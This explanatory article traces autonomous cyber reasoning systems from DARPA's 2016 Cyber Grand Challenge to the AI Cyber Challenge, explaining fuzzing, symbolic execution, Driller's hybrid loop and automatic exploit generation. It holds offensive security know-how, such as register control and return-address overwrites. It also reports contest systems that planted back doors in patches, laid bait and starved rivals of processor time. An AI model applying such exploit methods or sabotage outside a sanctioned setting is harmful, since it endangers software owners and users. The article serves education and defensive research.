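# Autonomous cyber reasoning systems from the Cyber Grand Challenge to the AI Cyber Challenge

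## What is a cyber reasoning system, and when is it an agent?

A cyber reasoning system (CRS) is a program that finds security bugs in other software, proves that the bugs are real and writes patches for them, with no human help while it runs. Programmers have had separate tools for parts of that job for years. A CRS connects them, so that when one component finds a crash, another writes a patch and a third tests it.

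DARPA, the US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency, has tested such systems in two contests. The Cyber Grand Challenge ended in Las Vegas on 4 August 2016, when seven systems competed for almost ten hours, according to DARPA's *“Mayhem” Declared Preliminary Winner of Historic Cyber Grand Challenge* (2016). Their targets were binaries (compiled programs, without the source code) that nobody had analysed before, written for DECREE, a simplified operating environment built for the contest. Each system had to patch its own copies and attack its opponents' copies. The AI Cyber Challenge (AIxCC) ran from 2023 to 2025 and used real open-source projects in C and Java, into which the organisers had planted most of the bugs. Its systems scored by finding and repairing bugs and did not attack one another. Zhang, Park and colleagues (2026) count seven finalists, 53 target projects and around 143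 hours of running time in *SoK*, a study of the August 2025 final. Each team also had $50,000 to spend on large language models (LLMs), which the 2016 teams did not have. *ATLANTIS* (2025), a description of the system that won in 2025, names fuzzing and symbolic execution as typical techniques of the earlier contest.

Both contests banned human help. *PatchIsland* (2026) explains that teams in the later contest deployed their systems to cloud machines and could not interact with them afterwards. Every entrant was therefore "fully autonomous", a phrase the organisers and teams use freely. The phrase does not specify whether the systems planned their own work or followed a fixed sequence of steps without supervision.

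### One bug, from flaw to tested patch

FreeRDP is an open-source program for controlling a Windows computer remotely. For the 2025 final, the organisers added a flaw to the code FreeRDP uses to read security certificates. AIxCC's *reflect hospitalities*, named after the challenge, documents the flaw.

A certificate lists the names for which it is valid. To copy one of these names, the altered code reserves memory using the length from `strlen`, a C function that counts characters up to the first zero byte, but then copies the name using the length recorded in the certificate. With an ordinary name, this mismatch may do no harm. But whoever writes the certificate controls both lengths, and can put a zero byte near the start of a long name so that the code reserves too little memory. C does not check the size of the destination, so the extra bytes overwrite whatever is next in memory. This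 is a heap buffer overflow, which attackers value because the overwritten data may affect what the program does next.

The input that triggers the flaw must be a nearly correct certificate, with the right structure and text encoding, because the parser rejects anything else before reaching the faulty lines. A **proof of vulnerability** (PoV) is an input that reproducibly triggers a vulnerability in a way that a machine can check.

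The overflow may have no visible effect when it occurs. According to a University of Tartu course page, the C standard guarantees nothing after such a write, so the program may crash or carry on with corrupted data. Testers therefore compile the program with a **sanitizer**, instrumentation that reports a memory error or other violation as it occurs. The sanitizer in this case, AddressSanitizer, surrounds each reserved block with forbidden bytes and stops the program when it touches them. The published crash report, more precise than most bug reports from human users, records a write of 20 bytes into a 5-byte region and gives the lines of the source file where the program reserved the memory (line 452) and overran it (line 457).

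The organisers call the fix "quite simple", and the obvious repair is to use one length for both steps. The system then has to check that the patched program still compiles, that the PoV no longer triggers the sanitizer, and that the project's own tests still pass. Without the project's tests, a patch that made FreeRDP reject every certificate would look like a success. Zhang and colleagues found that all seven finalists ran this kind of loop, writing another patch when a check failed, though one skipped the project's tests.

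The organisers expected the PoV to be the hard part, but four teams scored with a PoV and only two with a patch, though several systems stopped working during the final, which also affects such counts. A small patch can also be wrong. In AIxCC's *lawyer depend*, a challenge built on the networking library Mongoose, the organisers changed a `>=` to a `>` in a check on how deeply data may nest, and they also left a buffer too small for a newly raised limit. A patch that only restores the comparison therefore leaves the second overflow in place.

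### How programs find such inputs

**Fuzzing** means running a program on many generated inputs and watching for crashes. Most fuzzers make new inputs by altering old ones, for example by flipping bits, deleting chunks or splicing two files together. This is enough to find some bugs. One of the first practice targets for the 2016 contest was a palindrome checker that a West Point cadet had written as his first C program. According to Lunge Technology's *Qualifying Event Style Sample Challenge*, the program set aside 64 bytes for input but read up to 128, so any long enough line of text overflows the buffer.

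A **seed** is an input that a fuzzer keeps and mutates to make new inputs. Good seeds matter most when the program accepts only a strict format. A fuzzer that starts from a valid certificate is far more likely to reach the FreeRDP flaw than one that starts from random bytes.

**Coverage** is a record of which parts of the program an input caused to run. A coverage-guided fuzzer compares each run with the record so far and keeps the input as a new seed if it reached new code, so its inputs gradually reach deeper into the program. The notes to a sample fuzzer in the Android source code describe a healthy run, in which coverage rises, the fuzzer adds new inputs to its collection, and AddressSanitizer then catches an overflow.

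A **harness** is a small program that feeds an input to the part of the software under test. FreeRDP had seven of them in the 2025 final, one of which passed its input directly to the certificate code. A bug that no harness can reach is a bug that the fuzzer cannot find. (Writers on AI agents use "harness" for something else, the software that runs a language model in a loop and executes its tool calls.)

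**Symbolic execution** runs a program on unknowns instead of concrete values. At each branch it records the condition for going each way, and a solver then looks for an input that satisfies all the conditions along a chosen path. Suppose that a program continues only if four bytes of its input equal one particular number. A fuzzer guessing blindly has one chance in 2³² (about 4.3 billion) per attempt, and would need about fifty days to try every value at a thousand attempts a second. A solver can work out the number directly from the condition. However, the number of paths can grow exponentially. A sequence of *n* independent branches gives up to 2ⁿ paths, so thirty branches can give about a billion. **Hybrid fuzzing** uses a fuzzer for most of the running and symbolic execution when the fuzzer stops reaching new code.

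A CRS runs many such tools at once on limited hardware, and its **orchestrator** decides which task runs next, on which machines and for how long. In the 2016 contest, a target was a *challenge set*, one service made of one or more binaries. In 2025, it was a *challenge project*, a codebase or a change to one. A *full scan* covers the whole codebase, while a *delta scan* covers only a recent change, as in the challenge with the FreeRDP bug. Systems in 2025 also received *SARIF reports*, which are static-analysis warnings in a standard format, and had to judge each one valid or invalid. They could score for planted bugs and for *zero-days*, which are real vulnerabilities previously unknown to the software's maintainers.

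### Running alone and choosing what to do

A thermostat can run for years without anybody touching it. It has a goal, in a limited sense, and responds to its surroundings. But it has no plan, and it can only switch the heating on and off.

*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) distinguishes autonomy, the extent to which an agent is designed to operate without user involvement, from agency, the capacity to form an intention and act on it. An agent that runs unsupervised in the background all day but can only call a calculator has high autonomy and low agency. An agent with many tools that stops to ask for the user's opinion has more agency and less autonomy. On this view, autonomy is a design decision, and the designer can raise or lower it without changing what the system is able to do.

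*Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) likewise puts autonomy and goal complexity on separate scales. The autonomy scale runs from a system that acts only as its principal dictates to one that performs all tasks without oversight. Above the level for systems with no goal, the goal complexity scale runs from pursuing a single goal directly, through breaking a complex goal into subgoals and balancing them, to generating new goals. A thermostat ranks high on autonomy, for its one task, and near the bottom on goal complexity. A CRS is harder to place. Finding, proving and patching vulnerabilities are clearly subgoals, but if the designers wrote that breakdown into the code, it is unclear how much credit the system should get for it.

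*Towards Agentic AI Governance* (2026) quotes a different definition of autonomy from the textbook authors Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig, who hold that an agent lacks autonomy to the extent that it relies on its designer's prior knowledge rather than on what it perceives and learns. By that standard, a thermostat has almost no autonomy, and a contest system full of hand-written rules has less than its "fully autonomous" label implies. The standard is reasonable, but it combines two properties that are useful to separate when discussing the contests. Here, **autonomy** means running without human intervention, regardless of who chose the goal or the steps. **Goal-directedness** is the degree to which a system itself chooses and revises its steps toward an end, from an open set of actions.

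Even scales meant to measure only autonomy tend to include planning as well. Feng and colleagues define five levels, named for the user's remaining role (operator, collaborator, consultant, approver and observer). An observer can only read the logs and press an emergency off-switch, which is close to the position of a contest team during the final. But Feng and colleagues also describe the agent at this level as planning over long time horizons and making all its own decisions. The contest rules guaranteed that the user would be absent, but not that the system would plan.

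*Building effective agents*, published by the AI company Anthropic, classifies systems by how their steps are chosen, a distinction many engineers use. It calls a system a workflow if LLMs and tools follow "predefined code paths", and an agent if the LLM directs its own process and tool use. Workflows suit tasks that divide cleanly into fixed parts, while agents suit problems where nobody can predict the number of steps. Anthropic warns that agents cost more and that their errors can compound.

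*Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) expands this two-way split into a series of levels, ordered by how much of the program's flow a model controls.

| Level | What the model controls | The pattern in code |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Simple processor | Nothing in the program's flow | Print the model's output |
| Router | Which branch the program takes | If the model picks A, run A; otherwise run B |
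| Tool call | Which function runs, with which arguments | Run the function that the model chose |
| Multi-step agent | Whether to continue, and with what | While the model continues, run the next step |
| Fully autonomous agent | New code, which the system then runs | Write code; execute it |

The table's levels are useful, but a CRS does not fit neatly into just one of them. Zhang and colleagues report that the 2025 finalists that used LLMs to make seeds for their fuzzers all had the model write a Python script that produced the inputs, and then ran the script. The last row of the table would class this as a fully autonomous agent. Yet the script does one small job, at a point in the process that the designers chose. Mitchell and colleagues' definition is narrower than their table because it refers to code "beyond predefined constraints", and those constraints are most of what one wants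 to know about a CRS.

Another common test is, by contrast, too broad. The glossary of *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) distinguishes an agent from a workflow by a three-step cycle of gathering context, taking an action and observing the outcome. A coverage-guided fuzzer repeats that cycle thousands of times a second. It takes a seed, runs a mutated copy and uses the coverage to decide what to keep. Hardly anyone would call it an agent, so people must mean more by the word than the cycle alone.

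It seems better to describe two ends of a range and then look at particular features. In a **bounded pipeline**, the designers fix the stages, permitted actions and stopping conditions in advance. In an **open-ended agent**, a model chooses each next step, using general tools and following no fixed sequence of stages. (An older debate in AI safety, about whether bounded AI services could replace general agents, concerns much the same contrast.) A real system can combine the two, for instance by running an open-ended agent inside one stage of a bounded pipeline.

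### Five questions, and a fuzzer's answers

Five questions locate a system, or one component of it, within that range.

1. **Who sets the objective?** A person may name the target and define success, or the system may pick targets and subgoals for itself.
2. **Does code or a model pick the next step?** This is Anthropic's distinction, and one system can give different answers at different stages.
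3. **What actions are possible, and on which systems?** The tools count, and so do the permissions and the machines within reach. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel rate the same power to act as more consequential in the physical world than in a simulation that somebody can reset.
4. **How long does it run, and what does it remember?** A model that answers one query and stops has little room to revise a plan. One that runs for days on its own notes has a great deal.
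5. **Who or what accepts the output?** It may be a sanitizer, a test suite, a contest's scoring program or a human maintainer.

A plain coverage-guided fuzzer, pointed at FreeRDP's certificate harness, makes a good first case because it is so familiar.

People set the fuzzer's objective. They chose FreeRDP, wrote the harness, and turned on the sanitizer, which determines what counts as a violation. The rule favoring inputs that reach new code is part of the fuzzer's source code. The fuzzer cannot switch from the certificate parser to a more promising part of the program.

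The fuzzer's code picks each step by the same procedure throughout a run. That procedure includes many random choices, so no one could predict the input the fuzzer will try an hour from now, and a long run can look like exploration. But the randomness doesn't make the fuzzer goal-directed to any interesting degree.

The fuzzer's only action is to pass bytes to the harness. It does not edit source code, open a web page or log in to another machine. Its only effects are those of the code under test. A harness that wrote to real files could therefore do some damage, which is a reason to run fuzzers in a throwaway environment.

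It runs until a time limit or until a person stops it, and it keeps a folder of seeds, a record of coverage and any inputs that caused crashes. It has no plan, but it can still find many bugs. Zhang and colleagues ran an off-the-shelf parallel fuzzer on the targets of the 2025 final, with three attempts of up to six hours each and 16 processor cores for each harness. It found 34 of the 63 bugs that the organisers had set, 30 of the 40 in C and 4 of the 23 in Java. The fuzzer had an advantage over the contestants, because the researchers ran it only on harnesses that they knew could reach a bug, and no contestant had that information.

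The sanitizer's report is enough to establish that a violation happened, and anyone can confirm it by running the input again, but people must decide what to do about the crash. The AIxCC archive describes a real case that the organisers reused as a challenge. The author of libexif, a library that reads the data cameras store in photographs, misused a macro and introduced a buffer overflow. OSS-Fuzz, a service that continuously fuzzes open-source projects, caught it at once, and he fixed it the next day. The fuzzer only produced the crash, so he still had to work out the cause, write a repair and check that it was right. A CRS has to do all of that without him.

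## How did the 2016 contest make unattended operation possible?

People who debug software deal with unexpected problems, such as a program that won't start because a file is missing or one that crashes only some of the time. They also judge things like whether a crash matters and whether a repair has broken something else. Nobody could give the 2016 systems this help once the final began. DARPA removed most of the need for it by commissioning every target program for DECREE, an environment it had designed itself.

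### Seven system calls

A program gets services from its operating system through system calls. Ordinary Linux has several hundred, but DECREE, a modified Linux for 32-bit x86 processors, has only seven, as specified in DARPA's *CGCABI*. They let a program end itself (`_terminate`), send data (`transmit`), receive data (`receive`), wait until a connection is ready (`fdwait`), reserve and release memory (`allocate` and `deallocate`), and get random bytes (`random`). There is no call for opening a file, reading the clock, or starting another process or thread.

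Symbolic execution benefits greatly from this. Suppose a program writes part of its input to a file and reads it back later. A tool that tracks the input as unknowns needs a model of the file system, or it will lose track of them when they leave the program's memory. Every system call needs such a model, and a mistake in one can lead the analysis down a path the real program would never take. DECREE's seven calls are few enough for a small team to model completely. *Cyber Grand Shellphish* (Team Shellphish, 2017), an account of building the third-placed Mechanical Phish, reports that many team members thought DECREE was "the biggest thing that made the CGC possible" with the technology of the time.

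The rules for writing target programs removed further obstacles. DARPA's *Submitting a Challenge Binary* required each program to contain all of its own code, so no tool had to find and analyse outside libraries. It also barred hand-written assembly language intended to obscure a program. With few exceptions, the machine code came from one known compiler, so the teams could tune their tools to its output.

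Authors could still write complicated programs. DECREE has no file system, so Jason Williams of Cromulence, a company that wrote targets for the contest, put one inside his program. It simulates a flash storage device with up to 128 files, and its flaw is that a command to close a file accepts a negative file number. An analysis tool can execute and track this file system like any other program code.

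### The same run every time

When a fuzzer finds a crash, another component has to reproduce it before it can build an exploit or test a patch. In ordinary software, the second run may differ because the time has changed, threads have run in a different order, or the program has drawn new random numbers. If the crash doesn't recur, an automatic system may discard a real bug that a person could have investigated by retrying a few times and forming a theory.

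DECREE fixes nearly everything that could vary between runs. Each program starts with specified register values and its stack (working memory) at a set address, and it receives no command-line arguments or environment variables. The specification leaves the behaviour of the processor's timing and random-number instructions undefined, so program authors could not rely on them. *What is DECREE?* (2016), by Legitimate Business Syndicate, the group that ran the hacking contest at the DEF CON conference, compares a DECREE program to a pure mathematical function because, given the same starting conditions and inputs, it should execute the same instructions and access the same memory every time. The group describes the ban on files as a tradeoff for this property.

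Programs could still use random data, but the organisers supplied all of it from a pseudorandom generator with a known seed, according to *House Rules* (Price, Zhivich and colleagues, 2018), an account by the designers of the scoring. Rerunning a round with the same inputs should therefore give the same scores. Control over random data also helped the teams in their own laboratories. Shellphish made `random` return constants during fuzzing, so every run was identical until the program first received input, and its fuzzer could skip the repeated start-up work.

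Timing still varied between machines. DARPA's *Event FAQ* describes a long line of text that crashed CADET_00001, the cadet's palindrome checker, when a team sent it by hand but did nothing when sent from a PoV file. The program sends a greeting before it reads anything, and the PoV sometimes closed the connection so early that the greeting failed and the program exited cleanly. The organisers had similar trouble with their own equipment. Price and colleagues got repeatable timings only after moving all of the infrastructure to FreeBSD, another operating system, and tuning it carefully.

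### Two tests for "exploited"

In the 2015 qualifier, an input counted as a proof if it crashed the program with a memory fault or an illegal instruction. Such a crash shows a flaw, but an attacker may only be able to use it to stop the program. For the final, DARPA wanted evidence of control that scoring software could check without an expert.

A Type 1 proof of vulnerability (PoV) shows control of the processor. The instruction pointer is the register that holds the address of the next instruction, so an attacker who can set it can choose what the program does next. DARPA's *Understanding Proofs of Vulnerability in CFE* describes the procedure. The PoV is a small program connected to both the target and the referee, the contest's scoring software.

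1. The PoV declares which bits of the instruction pointer it can control, and which bits of one other register. It must claim at least 20 of the 32 bits in each.
2. The referee replies with values for those bits.
3. The PoV works the values into its input and sends this to the target.
4. The target must crash with exactly those values in both registers.

A random crash would match 40 chosen bits about once in a trillion attempts. The referee supplies the values only after the PoV has started, so replaying an earlier successful attack will normally fail.

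A **Type 2** proof shows a leak. The referee puts 4,096 random bytes, new for each connection, at a known address in the target's memory. The PoV must report any four consecutive bytes from this *flag page*. Price and colleagues describe the Type 1 proof as a stand-in for running code on someone else's machine, and the leak as a stand-in for stealing a secret.

A random four-byte guess has about a one-in-a-million chance of matching somewhere on the page. Price and colleagues found that one team's system attacked with random guesses whenever it had no working exploit, and that one guess was right. The final limited each system to at most about 170,000 attempts, so a team that made one guess in every attempt had roughly a one-in-seven chance of at least one hit. The referee could not distinguish such a hit from a real leak, but these false successes were too rare to matter much.

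DARPA also had to define "repaired". Each author supplied a working proof for every planted flaw and a generator that could produce at least a million different tests of the program's normal behaviour. DARPA encouraged authors to give the flag page a real use, such as storing a set of passwords or the plan of a maze, so that a patch that corrupted the page would also fail the tests. People had therefore decided what counted as working before any system saw the program. The scheme suited the flaws DARPA had asked for, which were mostly classic memory corruption. It would not have worked for a bug that let one customer read another's invoices, because such a bug can be exploited without crashing the program or leaking the flag page.

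### From the qualifier to the final

The contest had 104 teams at the start, 28 in the qualifying event and seven in the final, according to *A League of Extraordinary Machines*, a talk by Davidson, a member of the TechX team. DARPA's *Cyber Grand Challenge Rules* (2014) applied the ban on human help to both the qualifier and the final. The ban covered all reasoning about the programs, including reverse engineering and writing patches. DARPA said it would have safeguards against cheating and keep them secret.

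The qualifier began at noon on 3 June 2015. Each system received 131 unfamiliar programs and had 24 hours to return a repaired version of each, with a crashing input if it could find one. The systems did not yet play against one another. Trail of Bits' *How We Fared in the Cyber Grand Challenge* (2015) is an account by a security company that narrowly missed the final. Its system found bugs in 65 programs and eliminated bugs in 94, but the repaired programs ran too slowly and it came ninth. Because no one was allowed to step in, the company had to arrange spare capacity in advance. It did not know how much work to expect and feared that a whole region of its cloud provider might fail, so it ran three copies of the system on 297 rented machines, when 17 would have been enough.

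Finalists rehearsed on the real infrastructure against a simulated opponent. DARPA gave out the programs for these trials in advance and let teams prepare the answers by hand, because the trials were meant to test the connections. Shellphish recalls other practice sessions that began without warning and usually lasted about 30 minutes. The team thought these sessions were too short to test the systems under load, and several systems showed signs of overload in the final.

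The final ran for 96 rounds. Lunge Technology's *Cyber Grand Challenge*, the official archive, gives start and end times just over nine hours apart, somewhat less than DARPA's "almost ten hours", so a round took a little under six minutes. The organisers introduced 82 challenge sets during the day, with at most 30 active at once. Systems played entirely through a programming interface, which let each one upload three things and download the programs, its network traffic, the scores, and reports on how its patches and attacks were doing.

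| Upload | Takes effect | Conditions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A PoV | Next round | Up to ten attempts per round against each rival's copy |
| A replacement binary | Two rounds later | The service is down for the round in between, and rivals can download the new binary |
| Rules for a network filter | Two rounds later | The service is down for the round in between, and rivals can download the rules |

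Legitimate Business Syndicate (2016) illustrated the timing with invented teams. ShadyTel uploads an exploit in round 16, and from round 17 the referee runs it ten times a round against Milliways, mixed in with ordinary traffic. Milliways notices the attack and uploads a patched program in round 20. Its service is down in round 21 while the other teams download the patch, and it works again in round 22. A third team, the Psychoholics, sees that the Milliways version is also faster than its own and adopts it.

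DARPA shared the patches so that no team could rely on a weak patch its rivals had not seen. Price and colleagues found no evidence that any team had exploited a flaw accidentally introduced by a rival's patch. Teams could add code to their patched binaries that crashed or clogged analysis tools, so Shellphish avoided running its heavier analysis on them. Several teams also put back doors in their patches in case a rival adopted one, but nobody did. As bait, one team's patches included an obvious overflow that was reachable in common analysis tools but not on the contest's hardware. Several opponents' systems tried to exploit it and failed.

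DARPA (2016) awarded first place and $2 million to Mayhem, from the Pittsburgh company ForAllSecure. TechX's Xandra came second and Mechanical Phish third. In *the only winning move*, an analysis of the contest data, fuzyll (2016) notes that Mayhem did nothing in roughly the last 30 rounds because it was receiving data too slowly. Its team could not intervene. But Mayhem had led for most of the day, as Zurier (2016) reported in *Team With Carnegie Mellon Roots Wins Machine Hacking Contest*, and the scoring formula also gave points to a system that left its services alone.

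### Hard programs, few permitted actions

The systems arguably did something difficult, since some of their targets recreated famous bugs. Lunge Technology's *Overview of released samples* describes a practice program that reproduced MS08-067, the Windows flaw that the Conficker worm exploited, and added a complicated precondition for reaching it. Cromulence's *CROMU 00097* recreated Heartbleed, a flaw in the encryption library OpenSSL that exposed memory contents and caused widespread alarm in 2014. Davidson says that systems identified and patched Heartbleed, Slammer and a sendmail bug in under five minutes.

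Other targets required several steps of reasoning. Joe Rogers, also of Cromulence, simulated a small office network whose switch fails to check one label on incoming packets. An attacker who forges the label can bypass the router and choose a source address that the router would normally overwrite. A password generator uses that address, so an attacker who controls it can work out the contents of the flag page. DARPA wanted targets that ranged from challenging to beyond the state of the art, and it seems to have succeeded, since competitors proved flaws in only 20 of the 82 challenge sets.

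However, a recreated Heartbleed is much easier to deal with than the original in OpenSSL. Price and colleagues call the targets simple services, much smaller than most real ones. Every target contained at least one flaw that network input could reach, whereas an analyst of real software does not know whether there is a flaw to find. DECREE also lacked defences that ordinary systems had long used. Its stack was executable and began at a fixed address, so unless the defender's patch prevented it, an attacker could place code there and jump straight to it.

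The systems had few ways to act. Under the 2014 rules, each was to administer its own server and connect to its rivals' servers. In the final, however, the systems could only submit files, which the organisers used to install patches and launch attacks. No system could log in to another machine or explore the network. Their exploits also could not do harm outside the contest. When DARPA announced the contest, it described DECREE as incompatible with any other software in the world and presented it as a safe place for experiments.

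The 2016 systems had only a short list of possible actions, but they still faced hard choices about which programs to work on, whom to attack and when a patch was worth a round of downtime. Their actions could also have effects that the organisers had not foreseen. One team built its PoVs so that, after scoring, they trapped the victim's program in an endless loop and used up the processor time that its other services needed, even though the organisers had limited the number of attacks to prevent this sort of disruption. The team had devised this trick and written it into the system beforehand, as others had done with the bait and the back doors. The final is good evidence that a machine could analyse unfamiliar programs alone, but weak evidence about how one would manage in unfamiliar surroundings, because DARPA had removed nearly everything unfamiliar except the programs.

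### Mayhem against human teams

The day after the final, Mayhem entered DEF CON's Capture the Flag contest, which had previously been for humans only. Legitimate Business Syndicate had changed the event to accommodate it. Every challenge was a DECREE binary, and teams uploaded patches and PoVs through an interface like the one in DARPA's final, with a more convenient version for people. Legitimate Business Syndicate also urged the human teams to build their own tools around this interface, so Mayhem competed on its own against people using automated tools.

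Mike Walker, who ran DARPA's contest, predicted that any result but last place would be shocking. Mayhem finished last of 15 teams, with 72,047 points against 73,368 for the team just above it and 113,555 for the winners, PPP, according to the organisers, Legitimate Business Syndicate (2016). They added that Mayhem had pulled ahead of human teams many times during the game.

The gap to fourteenth place was under 2%, which makes the result look closer than it perhaps was. In this format even an idle team collects points for services that nobody attacks, so the totals are a poor measure of how many bugs each side found. In the podcast episode *Can a Machine Think Like A Hacker?*, a ForAllSecure engineer gave two reasons for the defeat. The first was that DARPA's final had many programs of mostly easy or medium difficulty, while DEF CON had perhaps a dozen, all very hard, so working quickly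 on many targets at once was much less useful. The second was that the DEF CON organisers had to write their own version of the infrastructure, which was only supposed to be compatible with DARPA's. An unattended system has to be prepared in advance for small interface changes that people can usually work around.

### Moving the tools to ordinary systems

The teams adapted some of their tools for DECREE from existing software. Trail of Bits derived its core components from software that already worked on real Linux programs, and Shellphish used an off-the-shelf fuzzer with an emulator adapted to run DECREE binaries. In the source code of angr, the analysis framework behind Mechanical Phish, for example, a DECREE module supplies the starting state and the few system calls to a more general engine. To analyse an ordinary program, the same engine needs a far larger model, with files, threads,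 signals and shared libraries.

Most existing analysis tools could not handle DECREE binaries, so the *cb multios* project rebuilt the contest's programs for Linux and OS X, replacing DECREE's seven system calls with equivalents from the standard libraries. Researchers could then compare the contest's tools with others on the same bugs, though the programs still had planted flaws and known answers.

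Codejitsu, one of the seven finalists, used the symbolic execution engine S2E in its entry. GTISC's code repository *Cyber Grand Challenge* preserves material that S2E used there. S2E's developers had added hooks to DECREE for the contest so that the engine could follow a program. The current S2E documentation shows how to generate PoVs for a demonstration program on Debian, a standard version of Linux, though still a 32-bit one.

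An engine that runs on Debian still lacks the 2016 contest's referee. Ordinary programs have no flag page for an exploit to leak and no generator of a million tests, and many of their bugs do not involve memory. In the AI Cyber Challenge, sanitizers and the projects' own tests did much of the checking that the referee had done.

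## How did Mayhem and Mechanical Phish find and prove bugs?

Mayhem and Mechanical Phish, which came first and third in the 2016 final, both found bugs by combining a fuzzer with symbolic execution. Mechanical Phish is the better documented of the two because Shellphish published its code. Shoshitaishvili, Bianchi and colleagues (2018), in *Mechanical Phish*, put the system at about 100,000 lines, of which some 70,000 belong to the analysis framework angr. A dozen people wrote it in just over three months. These are the parts that analysed programs:

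| Part | Starts from | Produces |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Driller | A binary | Inputs that reach new code or crash the program |
| Rex | A crashing input | A PoV, by symbolic execution |
| PovFuzzer | A crashing input | A PoV, by trial and error |
| Colorguard | An input that may not crash anything | A PoV that leaks the flag page |
| Patcherex | A binary | Three patched versions of it |

Other components scheduled this work and chose what to submit.

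### Why one method is not enough

*Driller* (Stephens, Grosen and colleagues, 2016) distinguishes two kinds of program input. General input, such as a user's name, can be almost any string, while specific input, such as a hash of that name, has only one correct value. Checks on specific input divide a program into what the paper calls compartments. A fuzzer explores a compartment quickly but rarely passes the check that leads to the next one.

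The paper's smallest example is a program that reads four bytes as a number and calls a faulty function if the number is 0x0123ABCD. A random guess is very unlikely to match. Coverage feedback usually improves a fuzzer's odds, but it does not help here. An input with three correct bytes takes the same path as an input with none, so the fuzzer does not keep it.

Symbolic execution treats the four bytes as an unknown, *x*, when it reaches the same line. The fuzzer's inputs all took the branch where *x* ≠ 0x0123ABCD. The other branch needs *x* = 0x0123ABCD, which a solver can satisfy at once. The resulting input is the bytes CD, AB, 23, 01, because x86 processors store the lowest byte first. Stephens and colleagues' slides for the paper have a slightly harder check, in which the square of the input must be 152,399,025. The answer, 12,345, appears nowhere in the program, so copying constants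 out of the code would not help.

A program that defeats symbolic execution is just as easy to write. Suppose the program reads 100 characters and fails if exactly 25 of them are the letter B. Each comparison doubles the number of paths, so there are 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰, by the last character, a problem called path explosion. A fuzzer does much better because it keeps inputs that pass the comparison more times, regardless of where the Bs are.

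Symbolic execution is also slow on a single path. The engine interprets each instruction instead of running it directly on the processor, and the solver's task is NP-complete, so no known method solves every case quickly.

### The hybrid loop

Driller is a hybrid fuzzer built around American Fuzzy Lop (AFL), a popular program whose logic Shellphish left unchanged.

1. AFL mutates its seeds and runs the program on the results.
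2. It measures coverage as transitions between basic blocks, which are stretches of code without a branch. It keeps an input that causes a new transition. It also keeps one that repeats a loop a very different number of times, sorting the counts into buckets (1, 2, 4, 8 and so on) so that a long loop doesn't fill the collection with near-duplicates.
3. If AFL makes a set number of mutations without a new transition, Driller treats it as stuck. The number is proportional to the length of the input.
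4. Driller passes the inputs that AFL kept to angr, which traces each one symbolically along the path it took.
5. At every branch on that path, Driller checks whether the untaken side would be a new transition. If so, it asks the solver for an input that goes there.
6. The new inputs go back to AFL, which mutates them and carries on from the far side of the check.

In step 4, Driller has to follow a single path without permanently fixing the input bytes, because then there would be nothing to solve. It begins by constraining each byte to equal the one AFL used, which keeps the trace from splitting at every branch. When it finds a promising branch, it briefly drops those constraints, keeps the conditions the path has imposed so far, and calls the solver.

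Stephens and colleagues illustrate this by adding a second check to the program that counts Bs. The program now fails only if the text has 25 Bs and the next four bytes equal 0x42D614F8. AFL can find a text with 25 Bs but not the four-byte number. The trace follows that text through all 100 comparisons without splitting into separate paths, and the solver then fills in the last four bytes.

A counter triggers the switch from fuzzer to solver, and Driller's code follows the same procedure each time.

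One of the qualifier's programs, NRFIN_00017, needed three rounds of this loop. It accepts an electrical design from a client and models the connections. The program first expects a number that selects a mode, either 13980 to build a model or 809110 to examine one. AFL got stuck there after reaching 58 basic blocks, and the solver supplied both numbers. AFL soon got stuck again at a second check. Once the solver passed it, AFL found 271 more blocks in the code that parses the design. The third call to the solver produced valid codes for circuit components, which made another 74 blocks reachable. AFL then mutated those inputs until the program crashed, about two and a quarter hours after the start.

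### The test on 126 programs

The Driller paper reports a test on the programs from the 2015 qualifier. Stephens and colleagues left out five of the 131 because each consisted of several binaries that communicate with one another. They analysed the remaining 126 with symbolic execution alone, with AFL alone, and with Driller. Each program had up to 24 hours, as in the qualifier, and AFL had four processor cores per program. They replayed every crash in DARPA's test tools to confirm it.

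Symbolic execution alone crashed 16 programs, AFL alone crashed 68, and Driller crashed 77.

AFL alone found most of the crashes. Of the 58 programs it could not crash alone, it got stuck on 41 and kept finding new paths in the other 17 without reaching a bug. Driller called the solver for the 41 stuck programs but got new inputs for only 13, nine of which then crashed. Symbolic execution alone had also crashed three of those nine, so only the combination crashed the other six.

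In the 13 programs where the solver helped, AFL's first run found only 28% of the transitions that Driller eventually found. The solver got past a few checks with inputs that added another 15%, and AFL found the remaining 57% by mutating those inputs.

The comparison slightly favours Driller because it had an extra 64 cores for symbolic execution, shared among all the programs. More cores would probably not have helped AFL much with a four-byte check, but they might have helped with some of the others.

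Driller's 77 crashes equalled the total of the qualifier's top-scoring team. Stephens and colleagues warn against reading much into that, since the contestants had one attempt under time pressure, while the researchers could refine Driller as they went. Shellphish's own entry in the qualifier, an early form of the same idea built in two and a half weeks, crashed only 42 programs. In a mailing-list thread begun by Eißfeldt (2016), *'Driller' tool uses AFL*, Michal Zalewski, who wrote AFL, said he thought the approach was viable and the DARPA programs were probably a legitimate benchmark, but that new bugs in real, well-fuzzed code would be stronger validation.

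### From a crash to a proof

To prove a bug in the final, a system had to control two registers (Type 1) or leak data from the flag page (Type 2); a crash was not enough. Automatic exploit generation turns this into another problem for a solver, and it depends on a precise definition of success. *Automatic Exploit Generation* (Avgerinos, Cha and colleagues, 2014), an article by Mayhem's developers, presents a formal notion of an exploit as one of its main contributions.

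The tool first traces the crashing input symbolically. At the moment of the crash it has a formula for each register and memory location in terms of the input bytes. It then looks for an input *x* for which two things hold:

path(*x*) and goal(*x*)

Here path(*x*) stands for all the branch conditions that lead to the crash. Without them, a change to the input might send the program somewhere else before it reached the bug. goal(*x*) is the referee's test. For a Type 1 proof, it requires the instruction pointer to equal *v*₁ and another register to equal *v*₂, where the referee chooses both values.

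Shoshitaishvili and colleagues give the example of a function that greets the user and sets aside 20 bytes for a name. A longer name overwrites the next four bytes, which hold the function's return address. The trace shows that the instruction pointer at the crash equals bytes 21 to 24 of the input. If the input also controls another register, the solver only has to set the right bytes to the referee's values. If it doesn't, Rex can add constraints that put a few instructions in the name and make the function return to them. DECREE's unprotected stack made this easier than usual.

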